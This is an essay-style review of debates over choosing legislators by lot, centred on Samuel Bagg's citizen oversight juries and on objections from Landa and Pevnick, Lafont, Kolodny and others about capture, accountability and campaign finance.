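Samuel Bagg agrees with Guerrero and Landemore that wealthy interests have too much influence over elected officials, and that a lottery could reduce it. He disagrees about what citizens chosen by lot should do. He thinks they would be easy to manipulate if they had to write laws, but they could judge whether somebody else's decision was captured, much as a trial jury judges a charge it did not write.

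### Three routes of capture

Bagg identifies three routes by which wealth reaches officials, and he thinks a lottery can protect against each of them.

One way is to influence who gets the job. If a minister appoints the members of a regulatory agency, a company can put pressure on the minister, and if voters elect them, it can pay for a campaign. A company can do neither if the members are chosen by lot. Someone might try to rig the draw, but lotteries are so simple and public that cheating is difficult. Bagg thinks this is why rival factions that distrusted each other were willing to use them.

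Powerful people can also influence an official through her career. Apart from any hope of a later job in the industry, she needs the good opinion of colleagues and party leaders who can promote her. Some of this pressure is healthy, since it encourages her to follow professional standards. But her need for promotion also lets powerful people reward her for favours without doing anything illegal. A nurse who spends two weeks on an oversight jury and then returns to her ward has no political career to protect. A company could still try to bribe or threaten her, but Bagg notes that these crude methods are much easier to police.

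The last route is the outlook that officials share. Even a diverse group of politicians and regulators picks up common habits, such as deferring to experts and worrying about which party will benefit. Their political opinions are also more central to their identity than most people's are, so new information is less likely to change their minds. Often this does no harm. But if all the experts are too confident about some new kind of mortgage bond, officials who share their assumptions may never question it. Bagg thinks people with little political experience are more likely to do so.

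The lottery's protection is strongest on the first route, because money cannot affect a fair draw, whatever job the selected citizens are given. On the second route, most of the protection comes from short service and a small task. A citizen who spent three years writing energy law in one of Guerrero's single-issue legislatures could be very useful to an oil company afterwards, even though she was chosen by lot. Protection on the third route is partial, because ordinary people also have biases, some of which come from corporate advertising.

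Bagg takes the argument for the first route from the political theorist Peter Stone, who argued in 2011 that any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones. A minister who can appoint the best-qualified inspector can also appoint the one a donor recommended, and can usually claim that the donor's friend was the best qualified. A lottery prevents this only by ignoring every reason, including competence. Stone therefore recommends drawing lots when keeping out the bad reasons matters more than using the good ones.

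By Stone's test, it would be foolish to pick surgeons by lot. It makes more sense to pick people by lot to decide whether a contract went to the minister's brother-in-law, since most adults can follow the evidence. Bagg holds that overseeing officials passes the test and writing laws does not. Stone's argument applies only to the draw itself. Once the members start work, they have to weigh reasons again, including those that lobbyists give them.

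Resisting corruption is also different from resembling the public. *The lottery as a democratic institution* (Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, 2013) lists them separately among eight benefits that people claim for random selection in politics. Bagg points out that a panel can look like the population and still respond to the incentives that corrupt other officials. A trial jury is far too small to represent the public accurately, but it can still be hard to manipulate.

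### The facilitator dilemma

Bagg's doubts about lot-drawn legislatures concern how long members would need to prepare. He thinks ordinary people can handle complex political questions in the right setting, but legislation has no fixed subject, and decisions in one area affect the others. Money spent on flood defences is not available for hospitals, so a member judging a flood bill needs to know something about hospitals too. Bagg thinks even very gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers.

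If members served long enough to get that training, many people with families or businesses would have to refuse. Those who accepted would make friends in the capital, join factions and start thinking about what to do after their term. They would become career politicians who had entered politics by lottery, and the second and third routes of capture would reopen.

If members chosen by lot served for only a few months, they would depend on how the facilitators framed each issue. Bagg, citing the philosopher Lachlan Umbers, expects that facilitators would become very powerful and that concentrated interests would make extraordinary efforts to capture them. Voters could not remove the facilitators, and most would probably never have heard of them.

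Guerrero shortens the training by giving each legislature a single subject. But somebody still has to decide whether energy or health gets more money, and Bagg expects facilitators to settle such questions behind the scenes. Guerrero would leave these decisions to his structural assemblies, but those assemblies would face the broadest questions, so their members would need the most training or the most help.

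Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, political scientists at New York University, found a similar dilemma by looking at what legislators would gain from selling favours. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020), they assume only that people respond to incentives and that some will use public office for private benefit. An elected politician who wants another term has to limit how much she gives a company at her voters' expense. A legislator chosen by lot has no such reason to hold back, because she will leave office however she behaves. A trade association known for giving good jobs to helpful former legislators would not need to promise current ones anything, so a prosecutor would find little. Hiring five a year at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million, much less than a large industry could gain from one favourable rule.

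Landa and Pevnick consider three defences against this. Many members would have a strong sense of civic duty, but each would also know that one person giving in to temptation would not destroy the system. A state could punish members for abusing their office, as Athens did, but cautious people would then decline to serve. The chamber might still match the population in age and sex, but consist mostly of people who enjoy risk or want to be famous. Compulsory service would solve that problem, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict freedom too much and compare it to *The Hunger Games*.

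The remaining defence is that members who resemble the public will not pass laws that hurt people like themselves. Landa and Pevnick accept that this helps to some extent. But office gives members interests the public does not share. They could, for example, vote themselves higher salaries and pensions, or help a small industry that would reward them later.

Shorter terms would reduce the risk of capture by special interests, because members would have less to sell, but would increase the risk of capture by the bureaucracy. Members would depend more on civil servants, who know more about existing policy and can delay a reform they dislike until its supporters have left. Landa and Pevnick conclude only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that a legislature chosen by lot would be less corrupt than an elected one, and their argument supports that. They do not claim to have proved that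 it would be more corrupt. No country has such a legislature, so there is no direct evidence.

Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, doubts that the lot would bring the practical benefits its supporters expect. According to a 2019 summary on Equality by Lot, he argues that wealthy groups would also lobby members chosen by lot, whose inexperience would make them easy to influence. He also thinks any government has to look after the interests of economic elites because of their economic power. If a carmaker threatened to close its factories, a legislature chosen by lot would have as much reason to worry as an elected one.

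### What defenders of lawmaking by lot can reply

Elected politicians also rely on advisers, so the reliance of members chosen by lot should be compared with theirs. In *Legislature by Lot*, Gastil and Wright propose a lot-drawn chamber that would work alongside an elected one. They concede that it would be more at risk of control by its experts than a professional legislature is. But in most policy disputes, rival coalitions each collect technical evidence that suits their own side, which helps a lay member see what is at stake politically. Gastil and Wright also note that members of the US Congress spend at least a third of a typical day raising money. A member chosen by lot could spend that time studying and checking what her staff tell her.

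This is a good reply for climate policy, where both sides have well-organised groups. It is much weaker for a technical rule on drug labelling if the manufacturers hold most of the data and nobody else has the money to challenge them.

Guerrero's account of voter ignorance provides a better answer to Landa and Pevnick. When almost nobody is paying attention to a rule, an elected member can do a favour for an industry with little risk of losing her seat. Like a member chosen by lot, she may get a job out of it later, but she also needs donations now. So on obscure issues, selection by lot removes one reason to give in while sacrificing little protection. Giving up elections is more serious on issues that voters care about. The overall comparison is therefore uncertain, but both sides think capture is worst on obscure issues.

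Bagg also rejects the argument that lottocracy is a gamble worth taking, by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A transitional risk is the chance that a reform goes wrong while a country is introducing it, and bold people may reasonably accept that for a large reward. An inherent risk remains after the reform has succeeded. Manipulation by facilitators is an inherent risk, so it makes even a successful reform less valuable, however willing the reformer is to take risks. The distinction is useful, but the size of the inherent risk depends on how much organisers can sway a panel in practice, and Bagg's argument about that is mainly theoretical.

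### How a citizen oversight jury would work

Bagg's alternative is the citizen oversight jury. Suppose the two largest internet providers in a region want to merge, and the government agency responsible approves the deal. An official who voted for it used to work for one of the companies. Residents suspect a favour but have no evidence of a bribe.

Parliament could require a jury to review every merger above a certain value, or only when an outside group with legal standing appeals. Automatic review is safer here because the residents may not have the money to appeal, but companies might try to structure their deals to stay under the limit.

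Officials then choose jurors at random from the population and require them to serve for the whole case, which lasts from a few days to a few weeks. Compulsory service stops the jury from filling up with enthusiasts. Landa and Pevnick's objection to forced service is much weaker here because many countries already require this much of trial jurors.

The jurors answer one yes-or-no question that the law has fixed in advance. In this case, it might be whether the opponents have shown that the merger would harm the public interest. The jurors do not have to design a better merger or decide how the internet market should work.

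Each side has an advocate. A consumer group might argue against the merger, while lawyers for the agency defend its approval. The advocates are openly partisan and provide most of the information the jurors need. Bagg prefers this to a briefing by supposedly impartial staff, who might have hidden loyalties. He also wants to combine the juries with existing practices such as repaying the costs of people who bring successful challenges.

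The challengers have to meet a burden of proof, which lawmakers would set differently for different kinds of decision. For a defence contract, Bagg suggests, challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the contractor actively manipulated the officials. For a major merger, showing some harm to the public interest might be enough, even if the companies had not tried to capture anyone.

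If the challengers succeed, the jury could overturn the approval or only send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review. Bagg hopes that in some cases the prospect of a jury alone would make officials more careful.

The choice of burden would probably decide this case. Under the defence-contract standard the residents would lose, because having once worked for a company does not prove manipulation. Capture through career hopes or a shared outlook rarely leaves such proof, though these are two of the three routes to capture that make Bagg want a jury. Under the looser standard, the residents might win by showing that prices would rise by 15 per cent, and the official's old job would hardly matter. But the jurors would have to compare economists' forecasts. Bagg says lawmakers might also define harm broadly enough to include dangerous concentrations of power, which would bring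 the jurors closer to making policy.

A broader question lets jurors catch subtler capture but makes them depend more on whoever explains the issue. Bagg replies that people can often recognise a bad outcome without knowing what the best one would be. For instance, jurors can know that telecoms companies should not bribe the auctioneer without knowing which type of auction raises the most money for the state. He is right about bribery, but the merger is a harder case because reasonable people could disagree about whether the outcome is bad.

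The size of the jury would matter too. If 40 per cent of the public would vote against the merger after hearing the case, a jury of 12 that decided by majority would still block it about 16 per cent of the time because of who was drawn. A jury of 100 would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. Trial courts often deal with this by requiring a unanimous or nearly unanimous verdict, but this rule would favour whichever side benefits from a deadlock.

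### What money could still do to a jury

A company facing an oversight jury could not choose the jurors, and it would have only a few weeks to influence them. Courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial, and Bagg thinks the same methods would work here. But the company could still hire better lawyers and more impressive expert witnesses than a residents' group could afford. Repaying successful challengers would help only partly, because they would have to find the money first and would lose it if the jury ruled against them.

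Money could also influence the law that sets up the juries. An elected legislature would decide which mergers qualify, who may appeal and how much proof is needed, and lobbyists would try to influence those details. Bagg accepts this but points out that every kind of oversight body has the same problem. His point is fair, but his juries would still be weakest where the legislature is captured.

Bagg takes most seriously the objection that a jury adds one more body that can block decisions. If outside groups can appeal against environmental and financial rulings, so can the companies that those rulings restrict. A chemical manufacturer might claim that officials had approved a strict pollution limit to please a rival with cleaner factories, and ask a jury to overturn it. Even if the manufacturer lost, its appeal might delay the limit for months. Bagg therefore recommends caution, though he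 thinks experiments with these juries are worth doing.

A jury that reviews decisions also has nothing to review when a captured agency does nothing. Bagg's other suggestions include a larger body that could spend several months examining a whole agency, much as Athenian citizens chosen by lot audited officials leaving office. He also mentions Gordon Arlen's proposal for citizen tax juries, which would investigate and penalise tax avoidance by extremely rich people. This would use the lot directly against private wealth, as well as against the officials it influences. But these bodies would have wider tasks and sit for longer, so they would be easier to manipulate than a jury with two weeks to answer one question.

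### An elected chamber and a lot-drawn one

Many theorists propose, as a compromise, a parliament with one elected chamber and one chosen by lot. Abizadeh (2020), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, defends this combination because he thinks representative democracy must meet conflicting demands. Elections let people act politically and hold their rulers to account, but they work against political equality. A second chamber chosen by lot would offset some of that inequality while keeping the accountability.

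Gastil and Wright want the lot-drawn chamber to be as powerful as the elected one. In the published version of *Legislature by Lot*, each chamber can introduce bills and vote on the other's. Members might serve for two years with the option of two more, or for five years with about a fifth of the chamber replaced each year. They would choose committees according to their interests. After orientation, and before the most intensive training, the organisers would offer new members three months' pay to leave. The online retailer Zappos makes a similar offer to new staff, to get rid of people who only want the money.

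If both chambers must pass a bill, a company that wants a new tax break has to persuade two very different groups of people. But a company that wants to keep an existing tax break needs only one chamber to block its repeal, and it already knows how to lobby the elected one. The lot-drawn chamber would therefore protect better against new favours than against existing ones.

Wealthy interests could also try to influence the members chosen by lot. Gastil and Wright admit that these members would be vulnerable to bribes and propose internal oversight. Owen and Smith think the design would increase this risk, because returning members could keep their favourite committee seats and build up power over several years, which would make them obvious targets. Owen and Smith also defend political parties on this point, which is unusual among supporters of sortition. A party tells its members how to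 vote and watches what they do, so a lobbyist gains less by winning over one of them than by winning over a member chosen by lot, who would have no party.

Bagg thinks two chambers would be better than a legislature chosen entirely by lot, because parties would fight over the agenda in public. But he expects inexperienced members to take their opinions from those parties, and so to depend on politicians as well as, or instead of, facilitators. Some supporters of the lot also dislike the compromise. Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, argues in *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition* (2018) that pairing an elected chamber with one chosen by lot creates structural problems.

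A chamber drawn by lot might attract less lobbying if it had fewer powers. John McCormick would let its members jointly veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during their year in office. In *Lot and Democratic Representation*, the philosopher Alex Zakaras would let the chamber accept or reject the elected chamber's bills but not change them.

Landa and Pevnick show how elected politicians could get round both limits. They could weaken McCormick's veto by dividing a large law into many small ones, so that losing one would hardly matter. They could get past Zakaras's chamber by offering people only slightly more than they already have. For example, patients might pay $100 a month for a medicine that most lot-drawn members, after studying the issue, think should cost $40. If the drug industry has influence over the elected chamber, it can get a bill that sets the price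 at $90. The members can accept $90 or keep $100, so they accept. They could hold out for a better offer, but they could not make anyone propose one. A weak chamber would be harder to corrupt mainly because people would have less reason to try.

One way to reduce politicians' control of the choices is to give citizens more options. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper posted on Equality by Lot in 2025, proposes letting any elected legislator send a bill to a jury of about 500 to 1,000 citizens. The jury would choose between the competing bills and then disband. In the medicine example, one legislator willing to propose $40 would be enough to defeat the industry's plan. Juries would also appoint the moderators and could vote to remove them, though somebody would have to run those juries. Lobbies could still pay for advertising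 about the bills, and money would still affect which legislators got elected.

### A large body with short mandates

Owen and Smith try to make lot-drawn lawmakers hard to reach by keeping it difficult to know who they will be. About 6,000 citizens would join a national body for one or two years, preferably under a legal duty like jury service. The full body would meet only for training. Whenever a bill needed scrutiny, officials would call up some of the members by lot, divide them into assemblies of 150 to 300, and assign bills to assemblies by another lottery. An assembly would meet for perhaps 25 days at most, and its members would sit out the next round.

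If a lobby wanted 20 supporters in an assembly of 200 drawn from a pool of 6,000, it would have to bribe about 600 people before the draw. After the draw it would need only 20, but it would have much less time to find them and win them over. Owen and Smith model this defence on the one Athens used against the bribery of juries.

The assemblies would respond to bills rather than set the agenda, because Owen and Smith think a body that does both would attract lobbies and push its members into factions. The elected chamber would probably supply most of the bills at first, so it could still make the kind of narrow offer Landa and Pevnick describe. Owen and Smith would also let citizens bring proposals by petition. They recognise that organised interests tend to dominate such petitions today, and say the process would have to work differently.

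The voting rules would also affect how easily a wealthy lobby could influence the result. In one version, a bill passes if 60 per cent of the assembly supports it, fails if support is below 40 per cent, and otherwise goes back to the elected chamber. If 130 of the 200 members supported a bill, a lobby would have to persuade only 11 of them to switch to send it back. Another version, borrowed from the students' union at Leeds University, requires 75 per cent support to pass a proposal and less than 25 per cent to reject it, and puts everything in between to a binding referendum. There the lobby would have to pay for a public campaign, which could cost more, but wealthy groups know how to run one.

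A permanent organisation, independent of the government, would run the system. It would draw facilitators by lot from a pool of trained people, so no lobby could be sure which of them would handle a particular bill. It would also select an advisory board to oversee the briefing materials and the choice of expert witnesses. Owen and Smith do not say that the board's members would be chosen by lot. They admit that the danger of capture would remain, but say that random assignment would reduce it. Landa and Pevnick doubt that this is enough, because the citizens would come and go quickly while the organisation stayed. A wealthy industry might gain more from one ally on the advisory board than from any number of allies among the 6,000.

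## The case for keeping elections and limiting money directly

Bagg and the supporters of a two-chamber parliament want to keep elections partly because they doubt that citizens chosen by lot could resist pressure from wealthy interests. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, would reject a legislature chosen by lot even if nobody could corrupt it. She thinks ordinary citizens hold their power through elections, so abolishing elections to weaken the rich would take power from everyone else too.

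### Deferring to people nobody chose

Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a legislature chosen by lot would require blind deference from citizens, who would have to accept whatever a few people decide and would have no formal way to hold them to account. She summarised the argument in *Debating Sortition* (2023), a panel discussion published with Hennig and colleagues. If such a legislature sharply raised the tax on fuel, a delivery driver who thought the tax unfair could protest or write to the members. But she would have had no part in choosing them or their aims, and she could not remove them.

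People can rely on someone else's judgement without doing so blindly. A patient usually takes her doctor's advice, but she can find another doctor, much as voters who rely on politicians between elections can replace them at the next one. Landa and Pevnick also contrast accountability with deference, and add that the power to remove a government limits how badly it can treat the public. Citizens under a lottocracy could still criticise their lawmakers, but no stage of the process would require their verdict.

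Defenders of selection by lot reply that the members would resemble the public. Lafont thinks this resemblance gives the driver no say. The legislature may contain the right proportion of delivery drivers, but those drivers may favour the tax, and they have no duty to drivers outside the legislature. When she debated Guerrero for Phi Beta Kappa's *2022 Lebowitz Prize*, she called such members "the ultimate usurpers" because they look like other citizens without representing them.

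Some evidence from France supports her. In *The Oasis and the Mirage*, Théophile Pénigaud de Mourgues draws on his observation of two national citizens' assemblies there. Most members who answered a questionnaire at the Citizens' Convention on Climate said they represented themselves or people like them. By the end they distrusted the general public even more than they distrusted the government. But their task was to propose policies, and Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks a different design could give members a stronger sense of duty to people outside the assembly.

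Lafont also expects rule by lot to produce worse results. Climate policy works only if millions of people change how they travel and what they buy, and vaccination only if they turn up. Weeks of hearings might persuade an assembly's 300 members that a sacrifice is fair, but would not persuade people who missed the hearings. And once the public has no decision to make, politicians and campaigners have less reason to inform it. Guerrero answered that most people have no settled view on insurance or farm policy, and could reasonably trust people like themselves who had studied it. Lafont is probably right about laws like a fuel tax, which needs the tolerance of nearly everyone who drives, and Guerrero about laws like a rule on how much money insurers must hold in reserve, which needs the cooperation of a few hundred companies.

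### Equal chances and equal votes

Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati took the objection further in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). Landemore thinks a lottery treats people more equally than an election does, because everyone has the same chance of holding office. As Pénigaud de Mourgues reports, Lafont and Urbinati answer that a lottery equalises only the probability that someone will "exercise unilateral power over others", since after the draw a few hundred people give orders that everyone else must obey.

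They also dispute Landemore's description of elections as contests between people who stand out. Candidates usually run on a party's programme, and voters choose between programmes. The shy bus driver may never win a seat, but he can help elect a party that promises to raise bus drivers' pay. Landemore could reply that people with more money and education usually write the programme. That is a reason to open up the parties, but it doesn't show that the driver's vote is worthless.

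Niko Kolodny, the Berkeley philosopher who reviewed Guerrero's book for *Boston Review*, argues that an equal chance of power is not enough to make a country democratic. He imagines a country that chooses its legislators by lot when they are eighteen and lets them serve for life. Everyone would have the same chance of power, but hardly anyone would call it a democracy.

The natural reply is that members must rotate. Guerrero's plan would give about twenty times as many people a turn as sixty-year terms would, but nearly all adults would still never sit in a national legislature. The chance of serving can be low in smaller places too. In *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?*, Revel (2023) calculates that in a Belgian community of 76,000 people, which fills 29 seats every eighteen months, each resident has less than a 2.3 per cent chance of serving in a lifetime. In a country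 of ten million, even an assembly of 10,000 members replaced every year would give each person a lifetime chance of less than 10 per cent. Landemore herself accepts that the advantage of lotteries over elections becomes "quite thin" if people cannot plausibly expect a turn.

Revel defends the lottery differently, arguing that people who are never drawn would still have a good chance that someone with similar experiences would take part. She calls this passive inclusion and contrasts it with elections, in which a majority can exclude some groups indefinitely.

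The philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman object that lottocrats would disenfranchise nearly everyone and then reassure them that someone demographically similar will hold power. They consider it morally problematic to treat individuals as tokens of their groups, however well demographic facts predict political opinions. Even if a polling company could predict a 70-year-old widow's vote with 95 per cent accuracy, most people would think it wrong for the company to cast the vote for her.

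This objection is strong against anyone who says that a member's resemblance to the widow replaces her vote. It is weaker against Landemore's claim that everyone should have an equal chance of ruling, which doesn't require any member to stand in for a group. It hardly affects Bagg's juries, because the widow would keep her vote and jurors could resist bribery without resembling anyone.

### Whether lot-drawn members would answer to anyone

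Brett Hennig, co-founder of the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, rejects Lafont's claim that assembly members are unaccountable. In the discussion that Hennig and colleagues published, he points out that members must sign a public report and explain their reasons. A free press, independent courts and campaign groups can then examine their work. He adds that second-term US presidents cannot run again, yet nobody concludes that they are unaccountable.

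The comparison with a president is only partly convincing. Congress can impeach a president, and the president's party has to face the voters again. A legislator chosen by lot who gave poor reasons would keep her seat and her vote until the end of her term. Pénigaud de Mourgues also found that members of the French assemblies often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds, and quickly forgot their reasons.

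Landemore expects rotation to encourage responsible behaviour, because members will soon have to live under the laws they pass. This incentive would discourage a reckless income tax, which members would have to pay themselves, but would do much less to stop a favour to one drug company. The favour might cost each former member $10 a year in higher prices, while a job with the company could be worth $100,000.

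Guerrero defends selection by lot by separating moral accountability from political accountability. Greene reports that he thinks political accountability is not very valuable by itself, and that officials chosen by lot could be morally accountable just as easily as elected ones. She replies that the two kinds often work together. A politician who may lose her seat has a reason to listen to people she would otherwise ignore, and listening may lead her to take their claims seriously.

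Landa and Pevnick explain why the threat of removal matters in terms of pivotality, the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome. A legislator is far more likely than a voter to cast the deciding vote on a bill, so she has more reason to study it. But the same power lets her sell her vote, and only an elected legislator has to answer to voters for how she uses it. They cite evidence from Timothy Feddersen and colleagues (2009) that people decide more selfishly when their choices matter more and nobody holds them accountable.

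Landa and Pevnick argue that even if every citizen were equally competent, a legislator who wanted to keep her job would have more reason to serve the public than one who was certain to leave, so their case does not require voters to pick unusually able politicians. They make this argument only for well-designed elections, and they accept that no existing country has the best possible design.

### How much control voters have now

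Guerrero's most serious reply is that citizens would give up very little. He told Phi Beta Kappa that the 535 members of Congress already amount to rule by the few. Roughly 130 of them had more than $2 million each a few years ago, he said, and in many places one party always wins. Zakaras quotes a related comparison of voting to trying to control a thousand targets with one instrument. Landa and Pevnick agree that a single vote every few years is an imprecise way to control decisions on hundreds of subjects.

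But elections can have large effects even if they are a blunt tool. Guerrero, who criticizes elections, observes that a legislature may support a bigger military and oppose abortion and a minimum wage, then reverse nearly all of these positions when control changes. Kolodny quotes this passage in *Boston Review* as evidence that voters do influence policy. Voters decide which party carries out its plans, though donors may help decide what each party offers.

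Voters also don't need to understand every policy to judge a government. Landa and Pevnick argue that results are much easier to assess than the measures that produced them. A tenant can notice that her rent has doubled without knowing anything about planning law, and if enough tenants vote on that basis, politicians have a reason to find out which planning laws work. Guerrero relied on research by Achen and Bartels to argue that voters punish politicians for events outside their control, including shark attacks. Landa and Pevnick cite newer studies, among them Fowler and Hall (2019), that cast serious doubt on that evidence. Judging by results still fails when voters cannot see the results or trace them to a decision, as with a chemical that causes illness twenty years later.

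Guerrero also says that people who are not drawn could still protest, petition and organise. Kolodny asks why the members should listen, since Guerrero's case for the lottery assumes that voters' opinions are ignorant or captured. On that assumption, well-informed members should use outsiders' accounts of their own lives as information but ignore their views on policy. *A predictable critique of Guerrero's Lottocracy* (Equality by Lot, 2025), written by a supporter of sortition, admits that Kolodny makes effective use of this weakness. The objection has less force against Landemore, because she has more confidence in ordinary people's judgement and would let them overturn laws by referendum.

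### Which safeguards would also protect elected politicians

Kolodny's other main objection is to Guerrero's comparison of lotteries with elections. Guerrero would protect legislators chosen by lot with strict rules on gifts, contacts and later jobs. If an elected parliament could adopt the same rules, the lottery should get credit only for preventing the kinds of capture that elections cause. Only some of the rules would be easy to apply to an elected parliament.

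| Safeguard for lot-drawn members | Could it protect elected legislators too? |
|---|---|
| Drawing expert witnesses at random from a qualified list, and publishing who funds them | Yes |
| High pay | Yes |
| Assigning bills to groups of members by lot | Yes |
| Banning payments from interested parties | Partly, because campaigns usually depend on some private donations |
| Banning later jobs in the industries they regulated | Partly, because it costs a career politician or specialist more |
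| Limiting contact with lobbyists to official hearings | Only a little, because candidates have to meet the public and raise money |
| Secret votes | No, because voters need to know how their representatives voted |
| Having no campaign to pay for | No, though public funding can reduce the need for donors |
| Keeping everyone ignorant of who will serve until the draw | No |

Kolodny is right about several of the protections. An elected health committee could already choose its expert witnesses by lottery, which would make it harder for drug companies to supply all the testimony. But he underestimates how much easier some rules are to enforce on people who have no political career. In the 2014 essay excerpted by Equality by Lot, Guerrero argues that bribes should be easier to spot when members have no campaign to fund, since nobody could pass off $5,000 from an oil company as a donation.

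Bagg makes a similar case for banning later employment. In the exchange published by Hennig and colleagues, Lafont shares Landa and Pevnick's worry that members chosen by lot would do favours in the hope of later jobs. Bagg replies that the state could forbid them to work in the industry concerned afterwards. A baker who spent two weeks judging one bank merger would lose almost nothing under such a ban, whereas it would probably be unjust to a career regulator, who might have trained all her life in banking, and would waste her expertise.

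Bagg's reply works best for the short-term juries he proposes. The ban might keep an electrician who spent three years in Guerrero's energy legislature out of much of his own trade, and relaxing it for him would allow the influence it was meant to prevent. Secret votes give lobbyists less reason to pay members, because lobbyists cannot check how members voted. But the public cannot check either, which weakens the accountability through public reasons that Hennig describes.

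Kolodny also thinks Guerrero should compare his plan with a better electoral system than the American one. In a party-list system, people vote for parties, which win seats in proportion to their votes. Kolodny expects this to produce more parties, less attention to candidates' personalities and a legislature that looks more like the population. It would do less to limit the influence of money, since donors could turn to the party leaders who decide the order of names on the list.

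### Limiting money in elections

Rawls thought that protecting the fair value of the political liberties called for public funding of elections and restrictions on campaign contributions. Canada and the United Kingdom limit what parties and candidates may spend. Since 2017 Seattle has sent each eligible resident $100 in vouchers to give to candidates who accept limits on spending and private donations. A candidate who collected all the vouchers from 1,000 residents would have $100,000 without needing money from property developers.

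These measures reduce politicians' dependence on donors, and vouchers may help people without rich friends run. But wealthy people can still pay for advertising without giving money to a candidate. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) bars compulsory limits on campaign spending, and Citizens United v. FEC (2010) protects independent political spending by corporations and unions. Stronger limits would therefore require a reversal by the Court or a constitutional amendment. Guerrero's plan to abolish congressional elections would also need an amendment, probably a much less popular one.

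Limits on campaign money also don't stop wealthy people and companies from gaining influence in other ways, such as offering politicians jobs after they leave office or owning newspapers, and a lottery would leave many of these in place too. Landa and Pevnick expect energy companies to try to change public opinion about climate change under either system, since voters and randomly selected legislators would both come from the public. They think only a radical equalisation of resources could remove that influence from an electoral democracy. Lafont and Urbinati likewise say that sortition cannot reduce the political inequality that comes from economic power, and call for "profound social and economic changes".

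Pénigaud de Mourgues is unsure what this position means in practice. Someone has to make those changes, and he doubts that governments are as powerless against markets as people often assume. Having watched the French assemblies, he is confident that they threaten the interests of one class, the super-rich. This is one observer's judgement about advisory bodies, but it suggests one reason a critic of lottocracy might still want citizens chosen by lot to help with reform.

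Lafont accepts such a role when politicians have a personal stake in the rules. In the 2022 discussion she gives the example of electoral districts, since politicians who draw them can choose their own voters. Campaign finance involves a similar conflict of interest, because the legislators who would have to restrict donations won their seats under the existing rules. A citizens' assembly could draft the limits, and voters could approve them in a referendum.

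### Less influence for the rich, less say for everyone else

If a country replaced elections with a lottery, rich people could no longer choose and fund candidates, but all citizens would lose the vote. This would weaken poorer citizens more, because the vote is the only political resource that a cleaner and a billionaire hold in equal amounts, and the billionaire would still have lawyers, newspapers and research institutes.

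Votes also become more useful when people combine them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, 46 Islamic centres and neighbourhood groups, and 500 childcare centres. In 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state Senate. If Minnesota chose its senators by lot, ISAIAH could still lobby and protest, but it could not help elect them. It would have to rely on persuasion alone, where wealthy opponents can spend far more. The essay also argues that people accept political defeat because they have some prospect of winning later. Greene fears that reform movements would lose this prospect under lottocracy.

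A supporter of selection by lot can reply that people who are not drawn would lose little on obscure rules, where votes already protect them least. But they would lose much more on rent, abortion or the minimum wage. Nobody can reliably measure either loss because, as Enns showed, researchers cannot use the American data to separate the influence of average citizens from that of affluent ones.

Some proposals try to avoid this exchange by leaving the final decision to everyone. Lafont and Urbinati would let citizens start and approve laws by popular vote, while a minipublic selected and amended the proposals. *Madisonian Lottocracy* similarly proposes that assemblies chosen by lot narrow the options for a referendum. Ireland did something similar when it held referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion after assemblies made up mostly of people chosen by lot had considered them. Everyone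 kept a vote, but wealthy groups could still pay for referendum campaigns.

Landa and Pevnick would give the lot even less power. Their panels would study a question and publish conclusions that bind no one. If both the general public and a panel that had studied drug prices disagreed with existing policy, politicians would be under pressure to explain the policy, and voters might suspect capture. But Landa and Pevnick want the public to treat the panel's view only as evidence. If people began to follow panels automatically, lobbies would have as much reason to influence the panels as if the panels could pass laws. Landa and Pevnick suggest that lingering doubts about who takes part and what organisers tell the participants might help keep public trust at the right level.

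## Whether wealth affects who ends up on the panel

The claim that money cannot influence selection assumes a pure lottery, in which facilitators draw names from the whole population and everyone drawn serves. In real citizens' assemblies, facilitators hold one lottery to decide whom to invite and a second, under quotas, to fill the seats from those who accepted. A person's income could matter at both stages, and again just before the assembly meets.

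### Who receives an invitation

The first draw needs a list of names, addresses or phone numbers, and people missing from the list have no chance of a seat. Many of them are poor. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) notes that even official records such as electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and people who do not vote. Recruiting through social media misses people with poor internet access. Where records are bad, facilitators can pick places at random and invite whoever lives there, as the organisers of a global citizens' assembly did using satellite images.

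Germany has good population records, but its municipalities hold them, so facilitators have to choose towns before they can choose people. They would rather deal with a few town halls than hundreds, but inviting people from only a few towns would exclude everyone else. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests algorithms for choosing the towns on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. This problem is solvable, and much smaller than the problems that arise after people receive their invitations.

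### Who accepts

Spada and Peixoto used a database of minipublics kept by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In the 343 cases with a usable figure, the median share of contacted people who agreed to join the pool was 4 per cent, and nine in ten cases were below 11 per cent. About half the entries in the database have no figure.

Christopher Achen, whose research on voters Guerrero relies on, also raised doubts about assemblies in a symposium on Landemore's *Open Democracy*. He reports similar rates for some older cases.

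| Assembly | Share who accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 44% | Spada and Peixoto |
| United Kingdom, on Brexit | 23% | Spada and Peixoto |
| Iceland | 20% | Achen |
| Bologna, Italy | 17.5% | Spada and Peixoto |
| Ireland, two assemblies | 10% and 7.5% | Spada and Peixoto |
| Canada and the Netherlands | Well under 10% | Achen |
| Belgium | 3% | Spada and Peixoto |

These figures are only roughly comparable. For the Brexit assembly, 2,742 of the 5,000 people contacted were interested in principle, but only 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so its facilitators could have reported either 55 or 23 per cent.

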